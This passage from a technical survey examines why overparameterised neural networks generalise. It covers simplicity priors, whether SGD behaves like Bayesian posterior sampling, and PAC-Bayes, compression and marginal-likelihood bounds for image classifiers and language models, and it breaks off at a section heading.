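The team estimates that even at σ = 8 the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. A simple function is still unlikely to be drawn, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. Suppose each function has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−aK), with K running from 1 to 128. The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then proportional to 2^((1−a)K). If a = 1, every level of complexity is equally probable, which is close to what the team measured at σ = 1.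 An advantage of 10²⁵ for the simplest functions corresponds to an a of only about 2/3. Each extra bit of complexity then raises the total probability by a factor of 1.26, and functions in the simpler half of the range have a combined probability of about one in 2.6 million.

The same model gives a rough estimate of which targets 64 examples can identify. A function unrelated to the target fits all 64 labels by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. If a = 1, the target has a prior probability of about 2^(−K−7), so it is more probable than all the functions that fit by chance combined when its complexity K is below about 57 bits. If a = 2/3, the limit drops to about 29 bits. Under a uniform prior, the target has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ and is less probable than those functions combined, whatever its complexity.

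A further experiment separated the effect of the prior from that of the class. This time the team used 100 training examples and discarded every solution above a chosen maximum complexity. All the learners did best when the maximum equalled the target's complexity. As the maximum rose further, the random learner's error grew in proportion, as the classical bound for a finite class predicts, while the σ = 1 network's error barely changed. Enlarging the class hurts a learner that weights all functions in the class equally, but makes little difference to one that would rarely choose the added functions.

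Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks would be, without training any. If ε(K) is the error of the best few functions of complexity K, the Bayesian prediction after m examples is

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))ᵐ

The first factor comes from random networks and the second from the target function. Their product matched the main features of the trained networks for several targets and training-set sizes, and for both values of σ.

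Raising σ, however, changes both the prior and the starting weights, because the same distribution supplies both. A trained network might be complex only because it started from a complex function. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, a summary of the group's earlier work, had said that the optimiser might matter more in the chaotic regime. The preprint partly answers this worry with an exact Gaussian process calculation for a similar set-up. The calculation involves no starting point or training, and its results were close to those of the trained networks.

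The pattern also appeared on images. In networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, test error rose with σ and with the number of layers, both of which make tanh networks more chaotic. The team could not calculate the second factor of the prediction for these larger problems, so the evidence is less direct and rests on the resemblance to the seven-bit case.

Mingard (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that learning well requires the balance at a = 1. Since about 2ᴷ functions have complexity up to K, a probability of 2^(−aK) is roughly the function's rank to the power −a, and a = 1 is Zipf's law. According to the thesis, a prior that falls more slowly than Zipf's law guarantees some error on new cases, and one that falls faster underfits many targets. These results concern only the shape of the prior, not which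 functions are most probable.

### Does training sample from the prior?

Bayesian sampling would draw weights at random from those that fit every training label. Practitioners instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Theoretical work suggested that the two might be related. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how SGD with a constant step size moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, approximating a posterior if the step size is suitable. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that SGD would behave like a standard method for posterior sampling if its noise were equal in all directions and constant over time. In real networks the noise varies with direction and over time, so experiments are needed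 to test how closely SGD matches Bayesian sampling.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training and Bayesian sampling find each function. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They defined a network's function as the labels it gives to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible. They trained the network a million times from different starting weights and drew a million samples from the Bayesian posterior.

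The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. The two probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior. Agreement was similar for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. Adding max-pooling, a standard improvement to convolutional networks, raised the probability of the most accurate function under both training and the posterior.

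The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the posterior came from the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks and not from the network itself, because sampling weights until a network fits 10,000 labels would take impossibly long. Mingard and colleagues mention work by Wenzel and others that found larger differences between SGD and the posterior when sampling networks of finite width. Second, the agreement is less detailed than it appears from the hundreds of matching functions. Mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole labelling can be predicted from the error rates for single images. In effect, SGD and the posterior agree on 100 error rates, one for each test image. This is still informative, but two good classifiers might agree on which digits are hard to read for reasons other than a shared prior.

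Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 without a Gaussian process, using a method called guess-and-check. They drew random weights, checked whether the network fitted every training label, and repeated until one did. This gives an exact sample from the posterior of a finite network. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in small experiments, networks found this way generalised as well as those trained by SGD. Only small experiments are possible, because the expected number of guesses is one over the marginal likelihood of the training labels. If the prior gives the labels a probability of one in a billion, guess-and-check needs about a billion networks.

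Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, cite two later tests that contradicted earlier results. Peleg and Hein found in 2024 that, in some settings, widening a network helps SGD but does not help randomly sampled networks that fit the data. Alexander and colleagues showed in 2025 that gradient methods can do better than random sampling in matrix factorisation, where the learner fits a matrix as a product of other matrices.

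Random sampling can fail at matrix completion, where the learner knows some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest. Suppose the matrix is represented as a product of two random matrices with inner dimension H. Each entry of the product is then a sum of H independent terms, and different entries are uncorrelated. If the scale of the entries stays fixed as H grows, they approach independent Gaussian variables by the central limit theorem. In that limit, the known entries carry no information about the missing ones. Gradient descent from small starting weights often finds a low-rank matrix instead, whose entries do constrain each other. So in this problem the prior of a wide architecture is almost useless, and the bias has to come from the optimiser.

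### Counting the copies of a small network

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that guess-and-check generalises whenever a small enough network could have produced the labels. They assume that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, and that all settings of the weights are equally probable. Let p be the probability that random weights compute exactly the same function as the small network. Guess-and-check then needs at most about 1/p guesses, because a network that computes the true function fits any training set. Drawing these guesses does not require the data, so they act like a finite class of 1/p functions, and the classical bound for a finite class applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of the network it returns is below

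(log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / n

The remaining step is to show that p is not too small. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and no bias terms, and a network with ten hidden units computes the true labels. The large network computes the same function if ten of its hidden units copy the small network and the other 990 have output weights of zero. This fixes 1,000 input weights and all 1,000 output weights. The other 99,000 input weights can take any values, because they feed only into units whose output weights are zero.

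If Q is 256, p is at least 256⁻²⁰⁰⁰ and log(1/p) is at most 11,090. With 60,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the error is 0.185. The classical bound for all 256¹⁰¹⁰⁰⁰ weight settings is 9.3 with the same data, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1. The bounds differ because many weight settings can compute the same function. A function that needs few units leaves most of the weights free, so an enormous number of settings compute it, while few compute a function that needs every unit. A uniform prior over weights therefore favours functions that a small network can compute.

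In the same example, fewer than one in 10²⁸² of the weight settings that fit the data have a true error above 25 per cent, except with negligible probability over the choice of training set. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a standard PAC-Bayes bound gives a similar guarantee for the average error of the networks that fit. The marginal likelihood of the labels is at least p because the true function fits them, so counting copies gives a lower limit on that likelihood without the need to compute it.

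The bound gets worse as the large network widens, because every unused unit needs an output weight of zero. In the example it reaches 1 at about 9,800 hidden units. Deeper networks need more zeros, since each unused unit must have a zero weight into every copied unit of the next layer. If 990 of the 1,000 units in a layer are unused and the next layer has ten copied units, 9,900 weights must be zero. A multiplier on each unit's input, similar to what batch normalisation provides, reduces this number. Setting an unused unit's multiplier and bias to zero makes its output zero, provided that the unit outputs zero when its input is zero. The 990 units then need only 1,980 zeros.

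### Continuous weights and corrupted labels

This count breaks down if the weights are continuous, because a random weight then has zero probability of being exactly zero or exactly right. Madhow and Wang replaced exact copies with approximate ones in October 2026. They consider networks of rectified linear units with width W and depth D, whose weights lie between −M and M. Their learner draws uniformly from all settings of the weights that match the n training outputs to within a tolerance τ. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, matches the true function to within τ/2 at every possible input. An error here is an output that misses the true value by more than τ. With high probability, the error rate on new inputs is at most of order

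wdWD/n

apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs. The large network has about W²D weights, so the largest VC dimension is of order W²D², again up to logarithms. One factor of WD has shrunk to wd, the size of the smallest adequate network. The learner does not need to know that size.

The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. Consider first the settings that fit the data but have a true error rate above t. Any particular setting with such an error rate fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn). If the network has N weights in total, the average volume of these bad settings over training samples is therefore at most

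(2M)ᴺ × e^(−tn)

Next come the approximate copies of the small network. In each layer, w units have weights within a short interval, of length ρ, around those of the small network. The unused units have strongly negative biases and receive almost nothing from the copied units, so their inputs are negative and their outputs are zero. This restricts the biases of the unused units, and the weights into them from copied units, to intervals of length 2ρ′. All the weights leaving the unused units are free. If C weights are copied and S are restricted in the other way, the volume of these copies is

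(2M)^(N−C−S) × ρᶜ × (2ρ′)ˢ

Every one of them fits the data, so the settings that fit have at least this volume. Dividing the first volume by the second limits the expected share of bad settings to

(2M/ρ)ᶜ × (M/ρ′)ˢ × e^(−tn)

The free weights have cancelled, and they make up most of the network's weights when W is much larger than w. C is of order w²D and S is of order wWD, so the share becomes small once tn exceeds wWD times a logarithm. The remaining factor of d comes from ρ. The effect of a small change to the weights can grow at each layer, so a deep small network may tolerate only exponentially small changes, and log(1/ρ) then grows in proportion to d. Some deep networks are more stable and have a smaller factor.

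Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the training labels by a bounded amount. The learner still fits all the labels, and its error rate, now measured against the uncorrupted function, is at most of order W(wD + m)d/n. In the proof, the small network gains a component that fits the corrupted labels using narrow spikes, about m/D per layer. The combined network is still fairly small, so it has a large volume of approximate copies. The result requires the large network to have spare width for the spikes, the limit M to grow with n, and the inputs to be far enough apart that no spike covers a neighbouring example. The spikes only serve to estimate volume, and the sampled network need not contain them.

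If a fixed share ε of the labels is corrupt, the bound levels off at about Wε. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is then vacuous unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is corrupt, even ignoring constants and logarithms. This result also applies only at particular sample sizes, because the bound eventually worsens with log n.

All these bounds rise with the width of the large network. They show that extra size need not do much harm, but they cannot explain why larger networks often predict better. They also assume that some small network matches the true function, and no theorem about weights can establish that such a network exists for photographs or language.

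### The optimiser and learned features

Practitioners train networks with optimisers rather than by uniform sampling, and the choice of optimiser affects the result. In the experiment on odd and even digits, Mingard and colleagues obtained an average error of 1.53 per cent with Adagrad, which ran for 64 further passes after reaching zero training error, against 1.88 per cent with SGD. *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian* reports that smaller batches made functions already probable under the posterior more probable still. These effects are small compared with the difference between a 2 per cent error and the 50 per cent error of random guessing. The group therefore separates the question of why large networks generalise at all, which it answers with the prior, from that of why one good network is better than another, which is what matters when choosing between two working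 systems.

A regulariser can also strengthen the built-in prior. Mingard studied a network with discrete weights that corresponds exactly to a type of logical formula. The network's prior exponentially favoured functions with short formulas. Weight decay further penalised longer formulas, which improved generalisation significantly.

Feature learning is a more serious difficulty, because the Gaussian process used for the comparisons has a fixed covariance, whereas a trained network can change its features to suit the labels. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 preprint that their methods are unlikely to explain how feature learning improves generalisation, and that SGD may add useful biases. By 2025 Mingard's thesis limited the Bayesian claim to wide networks and took feature learning to begin where that claim fails. The early experiments used wide layers to stay close to the Gaussian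 process, which also made training and sampling more likely to agree.

A large change in features is not by itself evidence of good generalisation. The thesis lists a 2025 workshop paper by Göring and colleagues, including Mingard, entitled *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*. A network may also change its features to fit random labels, which does not help it on new cases. An account of generalisation based on features therefore has to explain why training finds useful ones.

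*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) starts from a matrix called the empirical tangent kernel, which describes, at each moment in training, how a gradient step that changes the output on one example also changes the outputs on the others. In a network that learns features, this kernel changes during training. Litman and Guo add up its effects over the whole training path and divide the possible patterns of training error into a signal channel, which contains the patterns that training reduced, and a reservoir, which contains those it left alone. They prove that errors in the reservoir have no effect on any test prediction, because training never made the weight changes through which they would have affected the outputs on new inputs.

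Within the signal channel, they argue that SGD favours real patterns over noise. A pattern that holds in the whole population pushes the weights the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to the training time T. The random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only as √T. Training can still memorise quirks of the sample, because the same examples return in later batches, but under the theory's stability assumption the push from these quirks is only about 1/√n as strong. This argument resembles Chatterjee and Zielinski's about gradients that agree across examples, but adds explicit rates.

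For squared loss and very small steps, Litman and Guo also prove that the changes in the test predictions are a fixed linear function of the changes in the training predictions, even if the kernel changes a lot. In their experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, and the linear function predicted the test changes with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5 per cent.

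Their practical results support the view that the optimiser contributes. They altered the optimiser Adam so that it updates a weight only when the average gradient in a batch is large compared with its variation between examples. This made grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalises, happen five times faster. Grokking is hard to reconcile with the claim that training samples from the posterior. If solutions that generalise take up most of the volume, as the network's later success suggests, the first solution that fits the data is not a typical sample.

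The theorem about the reservoir does not directly cover networks that fit noisy labels perfectly. An error in the reservoir stays in the training predictions permanently, so a network with no training error has none there. For such networks, the theory has to rely on patterns that training reduces only slowly and on the argument about SGD. The theory also takes the training path as given, because the linear function comes from kernels computed along that path. The architecture and starting weights determine both the first of those kernels and the prior over functions. A different architecture would send the same optimiser along a different path, and the theorems hold whether a path leads to good or poor predictions.

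## Generalisation bounds that include a prior, 2017 to 2026

From 2017, researchers used Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds to get informative guarantees for overparameterised image classifiers, and later for language models. Most had to alter the network, and some trained the prior on part of the data, so bounds with similar percentages can mean very different things.

### Adding noise to the weights

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) studied networks that sort handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into two classes. Bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous even for a network with only 72 units in its first hidden layer. Dziugaite and Roy suspected that gradient descent finds good solutions only where many nearby settings of the weights are almost as good. If so, one can add a lot of noise to the trained weights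 without raising the error much, which makes PAC-Bayes bounds tighter.

They took the distribution Q to be a Gaussian around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. They then adjusted the centres and variances by gradient descent to minimise the bound. Langford and Caruana had set the noise in their tiny network by moving one weight at a time until the training error rose. That method fails in a large network, where most single weights have almost no effect.

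The prior was a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, centred on a point fixed in advance. Since no single variance suits every problem, Dziugaite and Roy allowed an infinite list of them and gave the j-th variance a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability, so that the shares add up to one. Choosing the thousandth variance on the list adds only 14 nats to the divergence (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

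The resulting bounds on the error were between 16 and 22 per cent, whereas held-out data put it at around 3 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version of McAllester's theorem,

kl(training error, true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

where kl(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). If the noisy network gets 3 per cent of 60,000 training images wrong, a bound of 16 per cent corresponds to a divergence of about 5,400 nats. McAllester's own version would give 24 per cent for the same divergence. Spread over hundreds of thousands of weights, 5,400 nats is a small fraction of a nat each, so most weights can stay close to their prior distribution.

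The guarantee covers a network that draws fresh random weights for every prediction, not the trained network itself. The method does pass the random-label test, since according to Wilson it gives a vacuous bound for networks trained on noisy digit labels.

### Compressing image classifiers

A bound can use a short description of the network instead of noise. Wilson gives a simple recipe, which is to train a network with any optimiser and put its training error and the size of its stored file into the Occam bound. With 50,000 training images, however, the bound is vacuous unless the file is smaller than about 18 kilobytes, whereas a million 32-bit weights take up 4,000 kilobytes.

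Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, trained their networks in a compressed form from the start. They wrote the full set of weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of d numbers. Training changes only w. A short program can regenerate a random P and a random θ₀, so the description of the network consists almost entirely of w. They rounded each number in w to one of L learned levels and gave the commonest levels the shortest codes. If H is the average information per number, the total length is at most about

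dH + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits

For example, 3,000 numbers, each with seven possible levels and two bits of information, take about 6,200 bits to describe, which is less than a kilobyte. The prior halves a network's probability for each extra bit of description, apart from a small adjustment for marking where the description ends. With 50,000 examples, the penalty in the Occam bound is 0.21, and the bound on the true error is this penalty plus the training error of the compressed network. A larger d allows a better fit but takes more bits, so Lotfi and colleagues searched for the d that gave the lowest bound and added the few bits needed to record it.

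The bounds depended on structure in the data. They got worse when the team shuffled the pixels of the images, which does not change the VC dimension, and improved when θ₀ came from a network trained on other images.

| Dataset | Error of guessing | Bound, prior fixed before seeing the data | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
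| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Wilson cites the 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10 as an example of how tight these bounds can be. That figure depends on a prior trained on some of the CIFAR-10 images. The theorem still holds if the bound uses only the remaining images, but such a prior already concentrates on networks that classify photographs well.

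Lotfi and colleagues checked how much was left for the bound to explain by evaluating the network behind the trained prior on the remaining images and applying Hoeffding's inequality for a single function. This simple bound matched or beat the data-dependent bounds in earlier papers. With 10,000 images held back, the inequality adds only 1.2 percentage points to the measured error. It is in effect a validation test, and it works equally well whether or not anyone understands why the learner succeeds.

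For this reason Lotfi and colleagues consider the bounds with a prior fixed in advance more informative about why networks generalise. On CIFAR-10, their bound of this kind puts the error at no more than 58.2 per cent. This is well below the 90 per cent error of random guessing, so a preference for short descriptions accounts for some of the networks' success. But the bound is still several times the error of a good network.

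### From documents to tokens

Language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), pose two further problems. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, and the log loss has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* was the first work to overcome both. It treated whole documents as the independent examples and capped the loss by mixing each prediction with a small share of uniform guessing.

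The prior in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) again favoured models with short descriptions. To get short descriptions, the paper introduced SubLoRA, which combines the random-subspace method with LoRA, a technique that limits the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA generates the thin matrices from a short list of numbers. LoRA alone gave vacuous bounds on how often the model's top choice of token is wrong.

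Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A non-vacuous bound at the document level therefore requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which they say severely degrades its performance.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) keeps a prior based on compressed length but counts tokens instead of documents. It uses Azuma's inequality, a counterpart of Hoeffding's for dependent sequences, to limit the gap between the model's training loss and its expected loss if the next token were redrawn after each training context. There are far more tokens than documents, so the model needs less compression. However, the guarantee covers only new tokens after old contexts, not new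 documents.

### The bound of Finzi and colleagues

Finzi and colleagues applied the token-level approach to models trained with the most efficient split of computing power between model size and data. By the estimate they use, this means about 20 training tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, rounded to b bits per parameter, their bound is

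true loss ≤ training loss + C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

C = (N/D) × b × log 2 + a negligible confidence term

The training loss is that of the original model, and the true loss is that of the model after rounding and smoothing. Σ measures how far the loss on each token departs from its expected value under the model's predicted probabilities. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per parameter and one parameter per 20 tokens, which makes C about 1/9.

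| Term | What it accounts for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C log V | The length of the model's description | 1.22 |
| √(2C) | Mixing in some uniform guessing | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | The rise in training loss from rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Σ√C | Variation in the loss between tokens | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats per token. Adding it to the training loss of around 2 gives a bound of about 3.8 on the true loss, compared with a loss of about 11 for uniform guessing. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45.

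Much of the improvement over earlier work comes from a new inequality that takes account of Σ. It gives 1.22 nats for the largest term, while Azuma's inequality would give about log V × √(C/2), or 2.6 nats.

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training text and intermediate versions are public. For each size, they chose the version that had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, interpolating for the two smallest models, and rounded its weights to four bits. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because the rounding did not work properly on it.

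Both the bound and the training loss improved as the models grew. Σ fell roughly as 0.27 + 8,337 × N^(−0.54), which is about 0.75 for the smallest model and 0.3 for one with several billion parameters. (The worked case assumed 0.1, but using 0.3 would add only 0.07 nats.) The quantisation gap also shrank. The two largest terms did not change, because they depend only on V and C, and C is the same for every model with the same number of bits and tokens per parameter. So in this version of the bound, the evidence that larger models have smaller gaps comes from the two smallest terms.

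The prior contributes little to this bound. Giving each of the N parameters b bits assigns equal prior probability to all 2^(bN) settings, so the main term grows with the number of parameters, much as it does in the classical bound for a finite class. The bound also depends on the prior probability of one exact setting, so it does not improve when other settings compute the same function.

The count gives a non-vacuous bound only because the Pythia models have far fewer parameters than training tokens. At four bits per parameter, the same formula becomes vacuous at about one parameter for every four tokens. The image classifier that fitted random labels had 33 parameters per training image. By this measure the Pythia models are not overparameterised, so the result does not explain how an overparameterised network generalises.

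Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model takes from its data, whatever its size. Imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first token using the model's predictions, both of them train on that token, and they continue in this way to the end of the text. The length of the whole message is the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model:

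information ≈ sum over tokens of (loss when first seen − loss under the final model)

For the Pythia models, this came to about 600,000 × √N bits. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 19 bits per parameter, which is worse than rounding to four bits. But the information per parameter falls as models get larger, and the two methods should break even at around 20 billion parameters. Beyond that size, a bound based on this estimate would keep getting tighter.

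The estimate is not a strict upper limit, because it assumes that the final model gives the shortest possible encoding of the text for someone who has the model. If a shorter encoding exists, the model contains more information than the formula implies. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the loss curve is evidence that the complexity is low but does not explain why it is low.

### Bounding the error with the marginal likelihood

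The bounds so far use a prior over weights or their compressed descriptions. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead use a prior over functions. Their bound applies to learners that fit every training label, and a short argument gives a bound of the same kind.

As in Madhow and Wang's proof, the first step is to limit the bad functions that still fit the data, meaning those with a true error above t. Their total prior weight averages at most e^(−tn) over training sets, so with probability at least 1 − δ it is at most e^(−tn)/δ. All the functions that fit, good and bad, have a total prior weight equal to the marginal likelihood P(D). The bad ones therefore make up at most a fraction e^(−tn)/(δP(D)) of the posterior. Setting this fraction to γ and solving for t, with a small addition because t now depends on the data, gives

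true error ≤ (log(1/P(D)) + log(1/δ) + log(1/γ) + log n + 1) / n

for all but a fraction γ of the posterior. Suppose a prior gives the labels of 10,000 images in two classes a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. With δ and γ both at 0.05, the bound is 0.11. Random labels would typically have a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ or less, and the bound would be at least 0.69, which is worse than guessing.

Valle-Pérez and Louis calculated the marginal likelihood using the Gaussian process that each network approaches as its width goes to infinity. This Gaussian process is the prior, and it does not depend on the training labels. Their bound does not require compressing the network or adding noise to it. However, the bound covers functions drawn from the posterior, so it applies to a trained network only to the extent that training resembles posterior sampling.

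They also set out criteria for predicting the error well. The prediction should rise with the difficulty of the data, fall at the right rate as the training set grows, and reflect differences between architectures and between optimisers. It should also be close to the true error, quick to compute and backed by a proof whose assumptions hold.

Valle-Pérez and Louis ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures on five image datasets. Their bound tracked how the true error changed with the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set and the architecture, and was reasonably close to that error. It also captured the difference between two types of pooling, a step in which convolutional networks summarise neighbouring outputs. Valle-Pérez and Louis call their results on how much computation the bound needs and how rigorous it is promising but not conclusive. The bound cannot reflect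 the choice of optimiser or the width of the network, because its calculation involves no training and assumes infinite width.

They also proved that if the error falls as a power of n, as it often does in practice, the bound is within a constant factor of the best possible for large n. This result concerns the rate and doesn't determine the size of the constant.

### Testing the measures for fragility

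No bound can be tight in every case. Two sources of data can produce the same training set and lead a learner to the same function, which predicts well for the first source and badly for the second. A bound computed only from the training set and the function is the same for both sources, so if it is valid for the second, it is loose for the first. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, cite a 2023 paper by Gastpar and colleagues which proves that uniformly tight bounds are impossible in overparameterised settings. A tight bound therefore needs a further assumption about the source or the learner, which a prior can supply.

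Zhang and Louis tested whether measures of generalisation stay stable when the test error does. They trained a 50-layer convolutional network on the Fashion-MNIST images and computed its path norm, which combines the products of weights along every path from input to output. With SGD, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and went up and down. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of 10,000 as the data grew. The test error barely changed between the three set-ups.

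They also proved that some of this instability is unrelated to the function the network computes. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel any change in the overall scale of the weights before them. Training such a network with a constant learning rate and constant weight decay produces the same function at every step as training it with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably varying weight decay. The weights can be orders of magnitude larger in the second run, which increases any measure based on their size. Theorists continue to refine bounds based on weight norms. For example, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the noise differ between weights in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*.

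A standard PAC-Bayes measure with a prior on weights was less sensitive to the training set-up, but its values were nearly the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors differed widely.

Zhang and Louis make two criticisms of the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues. The first is that its divergence term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it did not reflect how much the network had learned from the extra data. The term stayed flat partly because the method describes a fixed number of coordinates, and that description can hardly get longer. A flat term is also not a fault in a guarantee, since the bound divides it by the training set size n.

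The second criticism is more serious. The compressed network had a large training error, which rose towards its test error as the amount of data grew. Most of the bound therefore consisted of the compressed network's training error. An ordinary network makes almost no errors on its training set, so the bound may reflect the effects of compression more than how the original network generalises.

The marginal-likelihood bound did better in these tests. On two-class versions of the datasets, it ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly and followed the slopes of their learning curves. It also rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the labels. It automatically passed the tests that vary the optimiser, because the calculation never uses a trained network. Zhang and Louis accept that its stability could come from leaving out factors that matter in practice.

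Feature learning is one such factor, because a bound based on a Gaussian process with a fixed covariance cannot reflect any benefit from learned features. Zhang and Louis treat the bound as a reference for checking other measures. They regard the advantage of finite networks over their infinitely wide limits as one of the most important things left to explain.

### Two bounds from 2026

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) puts the prior on the distribution that generates the data. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior over distributions that assigns random probabilities to the cells of any partition of the data space. A training procedure maps each data distribution to a network, so a prior and posterior over data distributions induce a prior and posterior over networks. The divergence between the prior and posterior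 over networks cannot exceed the divergence between those over data distributions, however many parameters the networks have.

Vashishtha uses a prior that gives equal weight to 256 cells and does not depend on training data. The reported bounds are 8.8 to 9.4 per cent for three convolutional networks on MNIST with test errors of about 1 per cent. If valid, these bounds would be lower than the 11.6 per cent that Lotfi and colleagues obtained with a prior fixed in advance.

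Vashishtha's MNIST bounds are not valid guarantees. The bound equals the training error plus 8.7 percentage points in all six results, which range from a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters to a network with 4.2 million. This added amount depends only on how many training inputs fall in each cell, so randomising the labels would not change it. A network that memorised random digit labels would get a bound of about 9 per cent but have a true error of 90 per cent.

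The formula does not follow from the theorem, because the theorem requires the divergence between the full distributions over data, while the formula uses the divergence after the data are grouped into 256 cells. Grouping can reduce a divergence but never increase it. The divergence here grows without limit as the cells get finer.

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that uses no prior. They divide the training set into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one of the parts. For each network, they build a classifier that gives an image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. They measure how often this classifier is wrong on the part left out, and how often it disagrees with the network there. They then use unlabelled test images to measure how often each of the five networks disagrees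 with the one trained on all the data. The sum of these three rates, each with a margin for chance, bounds the error of the fully trained network without requiring noise or compression.

For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 per cent. With the margins, the bound was 12.4 per cent and the test error 4.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6 per cent and the test error 19.4 per cent.

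Göring and colleagues compare these figures with the 58.2 and 94.6 per cent that Lotfi and colleagues obtained with a prior fixed in advance. The 16.6 and 44.4 per cent from the trained prior are a fairer comparison, because both methods learn from some of the labelled images and check the result on others. Against those figures, the new bound is moderately better on CIFAR-10 and level on CIFAR-100. It also has the advantage of applying to an unmodified network.

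Like the bounds with a trained prior, this bound is close to a validation test. Testing each network directly on the held-out data would give a tighter bound, because the network can be wrong only where the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong or the two disagree. Testing on ten thousand labelled test images would give an even tighter bound, about 5 per cent for the CIFAR-10 network.

Measuring the nearest-neighbour classifier's error separately from its disagreement with the network helps locate the source of the network's error. When Göring and colleagues widened an 18-layer network, the classifier's error fell steadily, but its disagreement with the network peaked near the point where the network could just fit its training data. In this experiment, the double-descent peak therefore came from the final layer, which failed to use features that were already good.

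They also tested whether the features matter for generalisation by adding a penalty that pushed apart the internal representations of images with the same label. Networks trained on photographs of house numbers still fitted nearly all their training images, but their test accuracy fell towards the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The penalty acted on every hidden layer and may have done other damage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the last layer. It does show that changing the learned features can ruin generalisation with little effect on the fit, and the Gaussian process bound could not reflect such a change. Göring and colleagues leave open why training on natural data produces features that group images by label.

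## Why a given prior should suit real data, 1996 to 2026

A bound that includes a prior is small only if the prior gives enough weight to functions that fit the data. Explaining a network's generalisation by its prior therefore leaves open why that prior should suit photographs or language. Counting arguments show that no prior suits most conceivable data, and that a learner cannot get its first prior from experience. Some proposed answers assume that the world is simple in some sense, while others try to do without that assumption.

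### Counting the functions that fit

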